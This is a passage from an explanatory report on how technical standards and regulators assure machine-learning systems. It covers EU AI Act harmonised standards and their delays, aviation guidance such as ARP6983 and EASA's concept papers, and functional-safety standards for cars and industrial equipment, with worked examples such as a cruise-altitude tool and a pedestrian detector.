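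EN 18286 took about eleven and a half months from the start of enquiry to citation. At the same pace, prEN 18228 would be cited in spring 2027, and the drafts on logging and cybersecurity by early summer. These dates are rough, because technical standards may attract more objections than one on management. For example, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) covers cybersecurity, where methods of attack can change while the committee is considering comments.

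### How late standards moved the law

JTC 21 was due to finish the standards by August 2025, a year before most of the high-risk rules were scheduled to apply. By that date, CEN and CENELEC expected to adopt the standards in 2026. Companies were facing legal requirements without the standards meant to explain how to meet them.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) describes the Commission's first proposed solution, which was to apply the high-risk rules only once the necessary standards and other support tools were available. Companies would not have had to comply without guidance, but the rules' start date would have depended partly on how fast a standards committee worked, so nobody could have known exactly when people would gain the Act's protection.

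Legislators chose fixed dates instead:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union published the change on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of the original dates. Its recitals, which give the reasons for the law, cite the late standards, the slow appointment of national authorities and the lack of bodies ready to assess AI systems. Finishing the standards on time would therefore not have solved the whole problem.

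The delay has a lasting effect because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model. If the hiring-software company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling that version after the December deadline without meeting the new requirements. Legislators intended the delay to give providers time to adapt, but it also gives providers a reason to release products early and then avoid major redesigns.

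The dates are fixed, but the standards may not be ready by then. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is drafting interim guidelines in case the standards miss the 2027 deadline. The guidelines could help a company choose a sensible method, but they would not give it a presumption of conformity.

### When the Commission writes the rules itself

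Common specifications are a stronger fallback, which the Commission can adopt under Article 41 if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline, or deliver standards that fall short of the request or don't adequately protect fundamental rights. It can do this only if no suitable standard has been cited in the Official Journal and none is likely to be within a reasonable time.

A company that meets a common specification gains the same kind of presumption as one that meets a cited standard. A company can use another method, but it must justify that its solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal a common specification, or the relevant part of it, once it cites a harmonised standard covering the same requirements.

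The recitals of the July 2026 amendments mention common specifications among the tools that were late. The Commission could use these specifications to fill a gap in the programme, but it would face some of the same technical problems as JTC 21. For example, if engineers have not agreed on how to measure the robustness of a hiring model, the Commission would also lack an agreed method.

### When a provider needs a notified body

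A notified body is an assessor that a member state has designated to check conformity with an EU law. Most providers of systems listed in Annex III don't need one. They check their own quality management system and technical documentation, then declare that the system conforms. The hiring-software company can do this even if it uses no harmonised standards.

The European Union's amending regulation confirms that, within Annex III, only biometric systems currently fall within the notified bodies' work. BSI's webinar slides are therefore wrong to state that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need third-party assessment. A company that relied on the slides could pay BSI or another assessor for an assessment that the law doesn't require.

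A provider of a biometric system can carry out its own assessment if it has fully applied cited harmonised standards, or common specifications, that cover the requirements. If these don't exist, or the provider has applied only some of them, it has to use a notified body. Late standards could therefore create more work for notified bodies while member states are still designating them.

Products covered by Annex I follow the assessment procedure in the relevant product law. For a medical device that already needs a notified body, that body also checks compliance with the AI requirements and examines the quality management system. Some notified bodies approved under existing product laws can do this work for 18 months from 27 July 2026. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the Act's requirements start to apply to these products.

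Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, a manufacturer keeps this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering every requirement in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 alone is not enough. If cybersecurity were the only subject without a cited standard or common specification, the manufacturer would still need a notified body.

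## How do recommended practices lead to approval in aviation?

A recommended practice leads to approval in aviation when the regulator accepts it as a means of compliance. The company applying for approval must still produce the evidence, but it doesn't have to persuade the regulator that its method is suitable. Regulators have long accepted such practices for conventional systems and software. For machine learning, the industry's document, ARP6983, still appears to be a draft in early December 2026, so companies and regulators are agreeing on methods one project at a time.

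### ARP4754 and the regulators that accept it

SAE International publishes methods for aircraft engineering as Aerospace Recommended Practices (ARPs). Committees of industry engineers write them, usually with staff from the regulators, and EUROCAE often issues the same text in Europe under its own number. One of the most widely used, ARP4754, covers the development of whole aircraft and their systems. Its current edition, ARP4754B, dates from 2023, and the European version is ED-79B.

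Engineers who follow ARP4754 start with what the aircraft has to do, such as slow down after landing, and work out what could happen if each function failed. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how this assessment sets one of five assurance levels, which determines how much evidence a developer needs. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for those with no effect on safety. The developer then passes requirements down to the software, which is covered by DO-178C, and the hardware, which is covered by DO-254.

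The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepted the previous edition, ARP4754A, as one suitable method in its Advisory Circular 20-174 in 2011. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) refers to the same edition in AMC 25.1309, part of its "acceptable means of compliance" for large aeroplanes. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* gives DO-178C as the classic example of this process, because an international committee wrote it and both regulators then accepted it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the 2025 paper, work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so it presents an industry view.

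An applicant can still propose another method but has to justify it. For example, under the FAA's *Rotorcraft Issues List 2025Q4*, a helicopter maker that wants to depart from the published guidance on metal fatigue must submit a plan for the FAA to evaluate. The maker may also need an issue paper, which records how the FAA and an applicant resolve an unusual question. This takes time and the FAA can reject the proposal, so most companies have good reason to use the accepted method.

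The mechanism resembles the presumption of conformity under the AI Act, but the regulator has a larger role because it approves the design before the aircraft enters service, whereas most providers of high-risk AI systems declare conformity themselves. A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress would have the FAA plan to use industry standards as means of compliance as much as possible, but the FAA would decide the extent at its "sole discretion".

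### Why tracing the code doesn't verify a neural network

DO-178C relies heavily on tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it. This works poorly for machine learning, because a model's behaviour comes from data.

Collins Aerospace has built a tool called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs far more computing. Suppose the tool must never suggest an altitude the aircraft is too heavy to reach. In a conventional program, an engineer could find the lines that compare the aircraft's weight with the limit. In a neural network, training spreads the limit across many numbers, which the code only multiplies and adds. An engineer could confirm that every line of code is correct, and the tool could still suggest an altitude the aircraft can't reach.

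Measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised doesn't help much either. If a conventional program has a separate branch for heavy aircraft, this measure will show whether the tests have run it. But every input to a neural network exercises all its neurons to some degree, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test can give 100 per cent coverage. Coverage could therefore be complete even if no test included a heavy aircraft.

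Engineers usually train the network on powerful computers, then convert it to run on a much smaller one in the aircraft. This conversion can also slightly change the network's outputs.

The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Existing methods are still needed to check that the code multiplies correctly and that the processor works, but they don't cover the part of the system that determines most of its behaviour.

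### What ARP6983 would add

SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 are writing ARP6983, or ED-324, to fill this gap. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, says the joint committee began in 2019 and lists companies, authorities and universities among its contributors. The committee published a statement of concerns about existing methods in April 2021 and a taxonomy in December 2024. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) says the taxonomy is not intended to give guidance or objectives.

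The first edition would apply to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems on the ground. It covers only supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on examples with known answers. The model can't keep learning once it is in service. The committee left human factors and information security to separate reports.

The draft's central concept is the machine learning constituent, one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. For the cruise tool, this might include the code that converts the aircraft's weight into the units the network expects. If that code mixed up pounds and kilograms, even a good network would give bad advice, so it makes sense to assure the code and the network together.

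Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the life cycle as a W. The first V covers the work on data and the model, and the second covers putting the model into ordinary software or hardware. The examples in this table are invented:

| Process | What the developer does | Example for the cruise tool |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and architecture | Defines what the constituent must do and how its parts fit together | Require a reachable altitude at any weight from 50 to 80 tonnes |
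| Data management | Sets quality criteria, then collects, prepares and divides the data | Look for gaps in the records of heavy aircraft, and keep the test flights separate |
| Model design | Builds, trains and optimises the model | Train a network small enough for the aircraft's computer |
| Validation | Checks that the requirements are correct and complete | Ask whether the aircraft ever weighs more than 80 tonnes |
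| Verification | Checks that the data and trained model meet the requirements | Measure the errors on the test flights |
| Implementation | Checks that the model performs as well on the real equipment | Repeat the test flights on the aircraft's computer |

"Validation" means much the same here as in DNV's practice, but machine-learning engineers also use a "validation dataset" to compare versions of a model during development. A team could therefore get excellent results on its validation dataset without having done any validation in the aviation sense.

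Conventional standards still apply to the software and hardware items. However, the developer cannot tell from the individual items whether the installed model still behaves like the trained one, and so must check this after integrating the items.

The requirements also have to specify where errors are acceptable. In its slides, the committee calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which seems too simple if one threshold covers every flight. Suppose the cruise tool gives bad advice on 100 of 10,000 test flights, an error rate of 1 per cent. If 80 of those errors occur among the 200 flights with heavy aircraft, the error rate is 40 per cent for heavy aircraft and about 0.2 per cent for the rest. The developer would need separate limits, or at least a requirement to check heavy aircraft separately, to find the problem.

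For aircraft, the first issue of ARP6983 goes no higher than Level C. Developers still have to carry out the usual hazard assessment, and they can't use ARP6983 if the result is Level A or B. The slides present this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. It would probably exclude a camera system that guides an automatic landing, for instance, because a wrong answer close to the ground could be catastrophic. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on any initial guidance for Levels A and B.

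### Has it appeared, and has a regulator recognised it?

SAE and EUROCAE planned to publish the document in June 2026, but they appear to have missed that date. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from August to mid-September, and SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still listed ED-324 as in development.

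EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The target for the reports on use cases and supporting information is 30 June 2027, so the first companies to use the document may not have its worked examples. A later issue should cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

There is also no sign that the FAA or EASA has recognised ARP6983 as a means of compliance. Both helped write it, but that doesn't commit either to accepting it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, for EASA to recognise it, the document must continue to cover both aircraft and air traffic systems, deal with the whole life of a machine learning constituent, and reflect a wide range of industry practice. The FAA has a more basic objection, that the document concentrates on how developers build a model and puts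 too little emphasis on evaluating the model they install.

### EASA starts with the framework

EASA has published its own guidance in a series of concept papers. The papers are not binding, but EASA already uses their objectives to set conditions for individual projects. Their main idea is learning assurance, which is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must meet its requirements, work on data it hasn't seen, and keep working despite small disturbances.

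Some of the objectives are demanding. One is to set a measurable limit on how much worse a model could perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. Others are for developers to define and verify the quality of their data, and to show that converting the model for the aircraft hasn't made it worse.

EASA classifies AI by its relationship with people as well as by the harm a failure could cause. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) describes Level 0 as automated information that is not linked to decisions, Level 1 as assistance to people, Level 2 as cooperation in which the AI acts under human oversight, and Level 3 as advanced automation with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from assurance levels A to E. The cruise tool would be Level 1 because it advises a pilot, and Collins and the FAA gave it assurance level D because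 bad advice would have only a minor effect. A system that worked with no human involvement could also have assurance level D if its failure did little harm.

Rulemaking task RMT.0742 is meant to turn this guidance into rules. Article 108 of the AI Act requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but those requirements don't apply directly to aircraft. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the task's terms of reference, sets out how this will be done. EASA first develops a general framework with acceptable means of compliance, then adapts the rules for particular fields such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

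EASA published the first proposal in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual fields. EASA had worried that ED-324 would be published too late to support this work, and its new publication target makes that more likely.

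The proposed rules and the industry document also differ in scope. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a trade copy of EASA's notice, the first proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without known answers. ED-324 leaves that technique out, so a company using it might have no agreed industry method for meeting the rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third concept paper that takes its guidance beyond the proposed rules by adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules or logic) and Level 3.

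### The FAA starts with projects

The FAA prefers to learn from real applications before it writes general guidance. The FAA gave no dates for adopting AI, while EASA anticipated fully autonomous airliners around 2050 in its roadmap (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*).

Collins's cruise tool was one of the first test cases. Collins deliberately chose a function with little potential for harm and gave the FAA a white paper on the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and test results. The two then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper. The FAA didn't relax the requirements even though the network was only a small part of a larger system. This shows that a company can agree on a method with the FAA without ARP6983, at least for a simple advisory tool, but it is much weaker evidence that one could do so for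 a system that could cause an accident.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has also said that it expects applicants to show how closely an installed model's outputs match the correct ones, what errors to expect in use, and how confident they are in those estimates. They should also show how much the outputs change when an input changes slightly, whether the data covers all valid inputs, and what happens outside that range.

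The FAA and EASA both want to begin with models that stay fixed in service and with less critical functions. They differ mainly in whether general guidance or individual projects should come first, and in how much weight to give the development process. Suppose the cruise tool's developer has flawless records, but adding 100 kilograms of fuel can change the suggested altitude by 4,000 feet. The FAA's questions would expose this problem immediately. EASA's objectives also include robustness to small changes, so a careful applicant should find the problem under either approach, but an audit that concentrated on the records might miss it.

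The records still matter because they may be the only way to find out that test flights have leaked into the training data. Asking for both kinds of evidence therefore seems best.

Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without agreement between the US and EU regulators, companies may have to certify the same system twice, and that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft. The concern is reasonable, although their employers would bear some of that cost. They suggest that the regulators recognise ARP6983 once it is published, run joint pilot projects, and use the existing US–EU safety agreement to accept each other's findings.

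### Testing the guidance on an aircraft's lights

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, at the University of Stuttgart, applied both EASA's guidance and an approach the FAA supports to the same prototype, ADIMA, which identifies devices plugged into an aircraft's computer. ADIMA distinguishes LEDs of different colours by measuring how voltage varies with current, then assigns each LED a suitable task. They considered using it for cabin lighting, at assurance level D, and for emergency lighting, at level A.

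ADIMA has two neural networks. A classifier predicts the colour of the LED. An autoencoder reconstructs the measured curve, and a large error suggests that the curve is unlike those in its training data. The team measured 20 LEDs of each of four colours, 20 times per LED, which produced 1,600 curves.

The classifier was correct on all the training and validation data and on 83.3 per cent of the artificially aged LEDs. It was always wrong on motors and empty sockets because its only possible outputs were colours, yet its confidence was usually 100 per cent. The autoencoder detected these cases easily because its typical error was 0.1 for an unknown device, more than 1,600 times the error of about 0.00006 for an intact LED.

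It was much worse at separating new LEDs from aged ones, labelling 14 per cent of the new LEDs as aged and 16.5 per cent of the aged ones as new. Luettig and colleagues considered this acceptable because aged LEDs still work. But their requirement for predicting an LED's health appears to allow only 5 per cent false positives and less than 1 per cent false negatives. Whether ADIMA meets this requirement depends on whether "health" refers to ageing or to outright failure. Aviation validation is supposed to settle such questions before testing.

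The team matched its work to many of EASA's objectives for data, training and implementation, and found the process similar to working with DO-178C. It judged that none of the objectives on ethics, explainability and human factors applied, because ADIMA has no contact with the flight crew. It also classified ADIMA as Level 3, which the guidance didn't yet cover at the time.

Excluding explainability altogether may go too far. A pilot doesn't need to know why a computer classifies an LED as green, but an engineer investigating a fault might. In its own safety argument, the team also calls for explainability methods to understand the model.

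The team did not meet some other objectives that applied. Some required formal plans that the team considered outside the project, and others required more independence between developers and checkers than a small university group could provide. The team didn't supply the measurable limit on performance with new data because it considered this unnecessary for cabin lighting, but emergency lighting would need it.

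The second approach, the Overarching Properties, came from a working group that collaborated with NASA and the FAA. It replaces a long list of objectives with three properties that an applicant must argue the system has. *Intent* means that the defined behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want. *Correctness* means that the system behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that any part of the system not required by the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect.

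For the emergency lighting, this exercise mostly revealed defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. The team couldn't show that it had listed every relevant operating condition or every kind of device someone might plug in. It had no agreed measure of how much test data was enough and couldn't be sure it had found every source of unintended behaviour.

One of its robustness tests shows why these doubts matter. The test data happened to include a different type of green LED that behaved electrically like a blue one. The classifier confused the two, and the autoencoder didn't flag the input because the curve looked like that of an ordinary blue LED. Following more of EASA's objectives might have led someone to check for other types of green LED, but a developer can't tell from either approach when the list of possibilities is complete.

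ARP6983 wouldn't cover emergency lighting, because Level A is above the document's limit. Cabin lighting is within the limit, but an autoencoder normally learns from unlabeled data, so a developer might first have to ask whether the document covers autoencoders.

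## How do road-vehicle and industrial safety standards treat machine learning?

Road-vehicle and industrial safety standards keep their established methods for ordinary hardware and software, while newer documents add methods for components that learn from data. ISO published the main addition for cars, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. For industrial equipment, ISO and IEC have published a technical report, but the requirements meant to build on it were still in draft in July 2026.

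### Functional safety and its levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. A forklift's emergency brake provides functional safety, whereas a wall that keeps people out of the aisle does not. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes the basic standard, IEC 61508, as applicable to every kind of industry. Under this standard, a company identifies the hazards, decides how far a safety function must reduce each risk, and manages that function throughout its life.

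The required reduction determines the function's safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function in frequent use, SIL 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4 at fewer than one per 100 million hours. Suppose the forklift meets ten people an hour and its camera misses one in a thousand. The camera would miss someone every 100 hours on average. If it were the only protection, that would be 1,000 times too often for SIL 1.

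Engineers can use component data to estimate how often hardware will fail at random. They can't do this for systematic failures, the IEC 61508 term for failures caused by design mistakes, which remain until somebody changes the design or the process behind it. The standard therefore calls for stricter development methods at higher safety integrity levels, to prevent these mistakes or find them before the equipment enters service.

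### Why a learned component doesn't fit

These methods assume that engineers can write down what the system should do. They can do this for a brake that must engage when a guard door opens, but nobody can fully specify what a person looks like to a camera. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the technical report on AI and functional safety, and the Bureau of Indian Standards publishes an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report explains that the specification is replaced by the choice of training data and the measure of error that training tries to reduce. An assessor then has no list of individual requirements to check the model against.

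Machine learning also produces unusual errors. A car's pedestrian detector can miss a person standing in front of a low sun even when every chip is working and, as with the aircraft's cruise tool, every line of code is correct. The same picture would produce the same miss each time, so the error fits the broad definition of a systematic failure, but an engineer has no faulty line to correct.

The developer can add low-sun pictures and retrain the model, but this may change how it behaves at night. TR 5469 warns that data added to reduce one risk can make the model worse at handling another, so the developer has to repeat the night tests as well. In conventional safety software, engineers usually design protective measures so that they can test each one separately.

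Ladkin (2024), a safety engineer, argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the techniques in IEC 61508 can't handle software whose internal workings are hard to analyze. Statistical testing could in theory replace that analysis, but Ladkin says its use for safety-related software is controversial. Some functional safety standards avoid the problem by forbidding AI altogether.

### Three documents for one missed pedestrian

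ISO 26262 adapts functional safety to road vehicles and covers malfunctions caused by hardware or by mistakes in development. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the design can't handle a situation or because someone misuses the system in a foreseeable way. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers unsafe behaviour caused by AI elements, including behaviour due to inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors.

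For the missed pedestrian, the division depends on the cause:

| Why the car fails to brake | Main document |
|---|---|
| A cracked connector interrupts the camera's signal | ISO 26262 |
| A coding mistake in ordinary software crops the person out of the picture | ISO 26262 |
| The sun overwhelms the camera's sensor, so the person doesn't appear in the picture | ISO 21448 |
| The person is visible, but the model learned from too few pictures of people against a low sun | ISO/PAS 8800, with ISO 21448 for the hazard to the vehicle |
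| A memory fault changes one of the model's learned numbers | ISO/PAS 8800, with ISO 26262 |

An engineer could start by checking the recorded picture. If it is almost completely white, more training would probably not help, and the company may need a better camera or a second type of sensor. If a person is clearly visible, the model and its training data are more likely causes.

The cropping mistake belongs under ISO 26262 even though it happens inside the AI system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) likewise applies ISO 26262 to conventional pre-processing and ISO/PAS 8800 to the model that estimates a battery's charge. That project didn't need ISO 21448 because it had no complex sensors. A pedestrian detector normally needs all three documents.

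Work under ISO/PAS 8800 begins with a safety argument and requirements for the AI system, then moves to data and model development. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources for those requirements, including a definition of the possible inputs and weaknesses discovered in use. For example, if drivers report late braking at sunset, the team might add a requirement for the lowest sun angle at which the detector must still work.

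However, a team also needs to know how often the detector is allowed to fail. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a measurable target for the AI component. The paper argues that the older standards don't provide such a target for SAE Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over.

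Calculating how often a machine-learning model can be allowed to fail can be difficult, because the answer depends heavily on whether other components fail in the same cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company accepts one failure to brake for a pedestrian per million hours, and that the car needs to brake for a pedestrian once every 100 hours. The car then needs to brake 10,000 times in a million hours and can fail only once. If a radar independently misses one pedestrian in 50, the camera's model can miss one in 200, because 50 times 200 is 10,000. But if the radar misses everyone the camera misses, the model can miss only one in 10,000.

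Of the documents compared in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most thorough guidance on machine learning. It recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness testing and artificially varied training data. The comparison found that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, although an annex to ISO 21448 discusses machine learning. It also found that none of the documents fully covers these networks' limitations.

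As a publicly available specification, ISO/PAS 8800 is subject to the six-year limit. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. In March, ISO received a proposal for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), a full International Standard. It would set general requirements for any AI method, and later parts would refine them for machine learning and other techniques. ISO also recorded that a proposal to issue a second part as another publicly available specification had been abandoned. The committee therefore seems to prefer a full standard, which takes longer and needs wider agreement.

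### UL 4600 asks for the whole argument

UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). It would cover the pedestrian detector in a driverless taxi, but not the same detector in a car whose driver has to watch the road.

UL 4600 requires the taxi company to produce a safety case, an assurance case about safety. It also contains long lists of prompts, or topics for the company to consider. Philip Koopman, who led the drafting, described the standard to Underwriters Laboratories as "a set of requirements and safety lessons learned" for the contents of a safety case.

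A UL 4600 prompt about lighting might lead the taxi company to consider low sun, but the standard doesn't prescribe a solution. The company could add a thermal camera, train a better model or keep its taxis off the road near sunset. It has to argue that its choice makes the taxi acceptably safe. UL 4600 sets no maximum miss rate, so the company also has to justify the limit it chooses.

The company has to do more than work through the prompts. The scope printed in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add their own topics. The prompts also have to grow with the technology. The third edition added driverless trucks to the scope, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

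### TR 5469 sorts AI by use and technology

The forklift is not a road vehicle, so its maker would look to IEC 61508 and related machinery standards. TR 5469 helps the maker judge how far those standards can deal with its AI. It starts with six usage levels, shown here with invented examples:

| Level | How the company uses AI | Forklift example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, with automatic decisions possible | A model detects people and applies the emergency brake |
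| A2 | In a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A model tells technicians that a brake sensor may be failing |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the code that triggers the brake |
| B2 | Only in development, without automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests more test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | A model plans routes through quiet aisles, so the forklift needs its emergency brake less often |
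| D | Separated from the safety function, with no effect on it | A model schedules battery charging on an isolated computer |

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing functional safety standards. A simple formula whose numbers an engineer chose by hand would usually qualify. Class II needs additional methods, such as special tests and checks on the data. For Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

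One product can contain components of different classes. The code libraries that run the forklift's neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is Class II or III. If the network is Class II and applies the brake, the maker needs the additional methods. If it is Class III, TR 5469 offers no solution at any level from A1 to C. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class, because the AI can't affect the safety function.

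A change in design can therefore be as useful as a better model. Suppose the maker adds a conventional laser scanner that stops the forklift whenever anything comes too close, and shows that the scanner alone makes the risk acceptable. The camera is then extra protection whose failure is no longer critical, so its use could move from A1 to C. But the scanner may also stop the forklift for every cardboard box, and the maker may have chosen a camera to avoid such stops.

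For a Class II model, the report suggests comparing the test data with the hazard analysis. The team checks whether every dangerous scenario appears in the data, whether the data covers reasonable variations of it, whether there is enough varied data, and whether results stay stable when the input changes slightly. For example, 500 pictures of one worker taken on one afternoon could include the low-sun scenario but would do little to satisfy the other checks.

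Ladkin doubts that the report describes all AI safety systems properly. One counterexample is a NASA project that used a neural network to help pilots control a large aircraft with engine thrust alone. The network kept adapting in flight and influenced the controls directly, whereas the passages Ladkin quotes describe a model that supplies information to a separate, conventional algorithm. Ladkin also says the report doesn't define "AI model", but the published version does, and it words the quoted passages differently, so part of his criticism seems to concern an earlier draft. His conclusion still looks right for adaptive control, because the report's classification table allows learning during operation only at level D.

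### TS 22440 will add requirements

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to add requirements in Part 1, with guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. AI specialists from SC 42 are writing the series with functional safety specialists from IEC.

The series was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. The comment period on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* had closed on 11 April. In *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, Belliardi (2026), secretary of the IEC committee for industrial automation, listed all three parts as in progress in May. IEC is also revising IEC 61508, so a company that prepares now may have to adjust to changes to both that standard and the series.

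The drafts supplement the older standards rather than replace them, according to Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440 Inside the Standard* (2026), a notice for a consultancy's webinar. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the direction of the work in a mailing-list message, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. He wanted AI developers to adopt familiar disciplines, such as managing requirements, controlling versions and proving that a concept works, instead of putting data into a system and being satisfied if it behaves well.

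Kindermann also expected the burden of explanation to shift. After an accident today, people would ask him why he had risked using AI in a safety function, but one day they might ask why he hadn't used it, if it could have prevented the accident.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

A company that has to argue for the safety of a learned component also needs a way to build the argument. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), at the University of York, provide one in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS combines a development process with templates for the safety case. It has six stages, applied here to the pedestrian detector with invented details:

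| Stage | What the team does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Describes the component, its surroundings and the safety requirements it has to support | The car must brake for people crossing the road, using a camera and a radar |
| Safety requirements | Translates these into performance and robustness requirements for the model | Detect a person 40 metres away, even with the sun five degrees above the horizon |
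| Data management | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Find out how many pictures show people against a low sun, and justify why that is enough |
| Model learning | Trains candidate models, tests them and records the choices | Reject a model that is accurate overall but poor at sunset |
| Model verification | Tests the chosen model on data that its developers have not used | Have other engineers measure its misses in low sun |
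| Model deployment | Integrates the model and tests it in the complete system | Check that the car still brakes if glare blinds the camera for half a second |

Each stage produces evidence and a matching piece of the argument. At the data stage, for example, the team uses the template to claim that its data is sufficient, state the requirements the data should meet, and point to the checks. If verification reveals many misses at sunset, the team can trace the problem back to the data or to a requirement that was too weak, and repeat the work from there.

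AMLAS is more specific about machine learning than a general instruction to write a safety case. It can also supply part of a larger safety argument, such as the one UL 4600 requires for a driverless taxi. But AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements, so a team that has misjudged how often the radar and camera fail together could complete all six stages using the wrong requirements.

Templates also need people to fill them in and check the result. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises an earlier set of machine-learning argument templates because this manual work may become unmanageable in a large system with many learned components. A self-driving car may have separate models for pedestrians, traffic lights and lane markings, and each may change several times a year.

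### Prescribe the method or set a goal?

IEC 61508 is largely prescriptive about software, with tables of recommended techniques for each integrity level. UL 4600 is mainly goal-based, which means it mostly specifies what a company has to show rather than what it has to do. ISO/PAS 8800 falls between the two because it sets out a process but leaves many of the technical choices to the developer.

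Prescribing a method works well when engineers already know an effective one, as they do for the code that runs a neural network. An assessor can check fairly quickly whether a company followed the method, and a small company doesn't have to invent its own justification. Suppliers' results are also easier to compare.

A prescribed test may be too narrow for the trained model. If a standard required tests with the sun less than ten degrees above the horizon, they would help expose the detector's original fault, but a car could pass them and still fail to detect someone at midday in the glare from a glass building. Adding a test for glass buildings would help, but other sources of glare could still cause the same failure.

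A goal such as "detect pedestrians reliably in all lighting the car will meet" covers reflections from a glass building without naming them. But a team that never thinks of reflections may believe it has met the goal, and a reviewer may make the same mistake. The company also chooses much of its own evidence, so a persuasive writer could make a weak system look well tested.

A fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how hard it is to choose the right test. An experimental Uber car hit a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. As Ladkin recounts, the car's sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her in the last five seconds before the collision. Uber had also disabled the automatic braking system that Volvo had installed, and Uber's own system braked only a fraction of a second before the car hit her.

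A prescribed limit on missed pedestrians might not have revealed the problem, because the sensors did detect something. A requirement to argue that the whole car would brake in time would have been more relevant, if somebody had questioned the unstable classifications and the loss of Volvo's brakes. Prompt lists can turn one company's accident into a question that every later team has to answer. They can't cover accidents nobody has imagined yet, so reviewers still need the time and authority to ask their own questions.

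## What guides assurance where the law names no technical standard?

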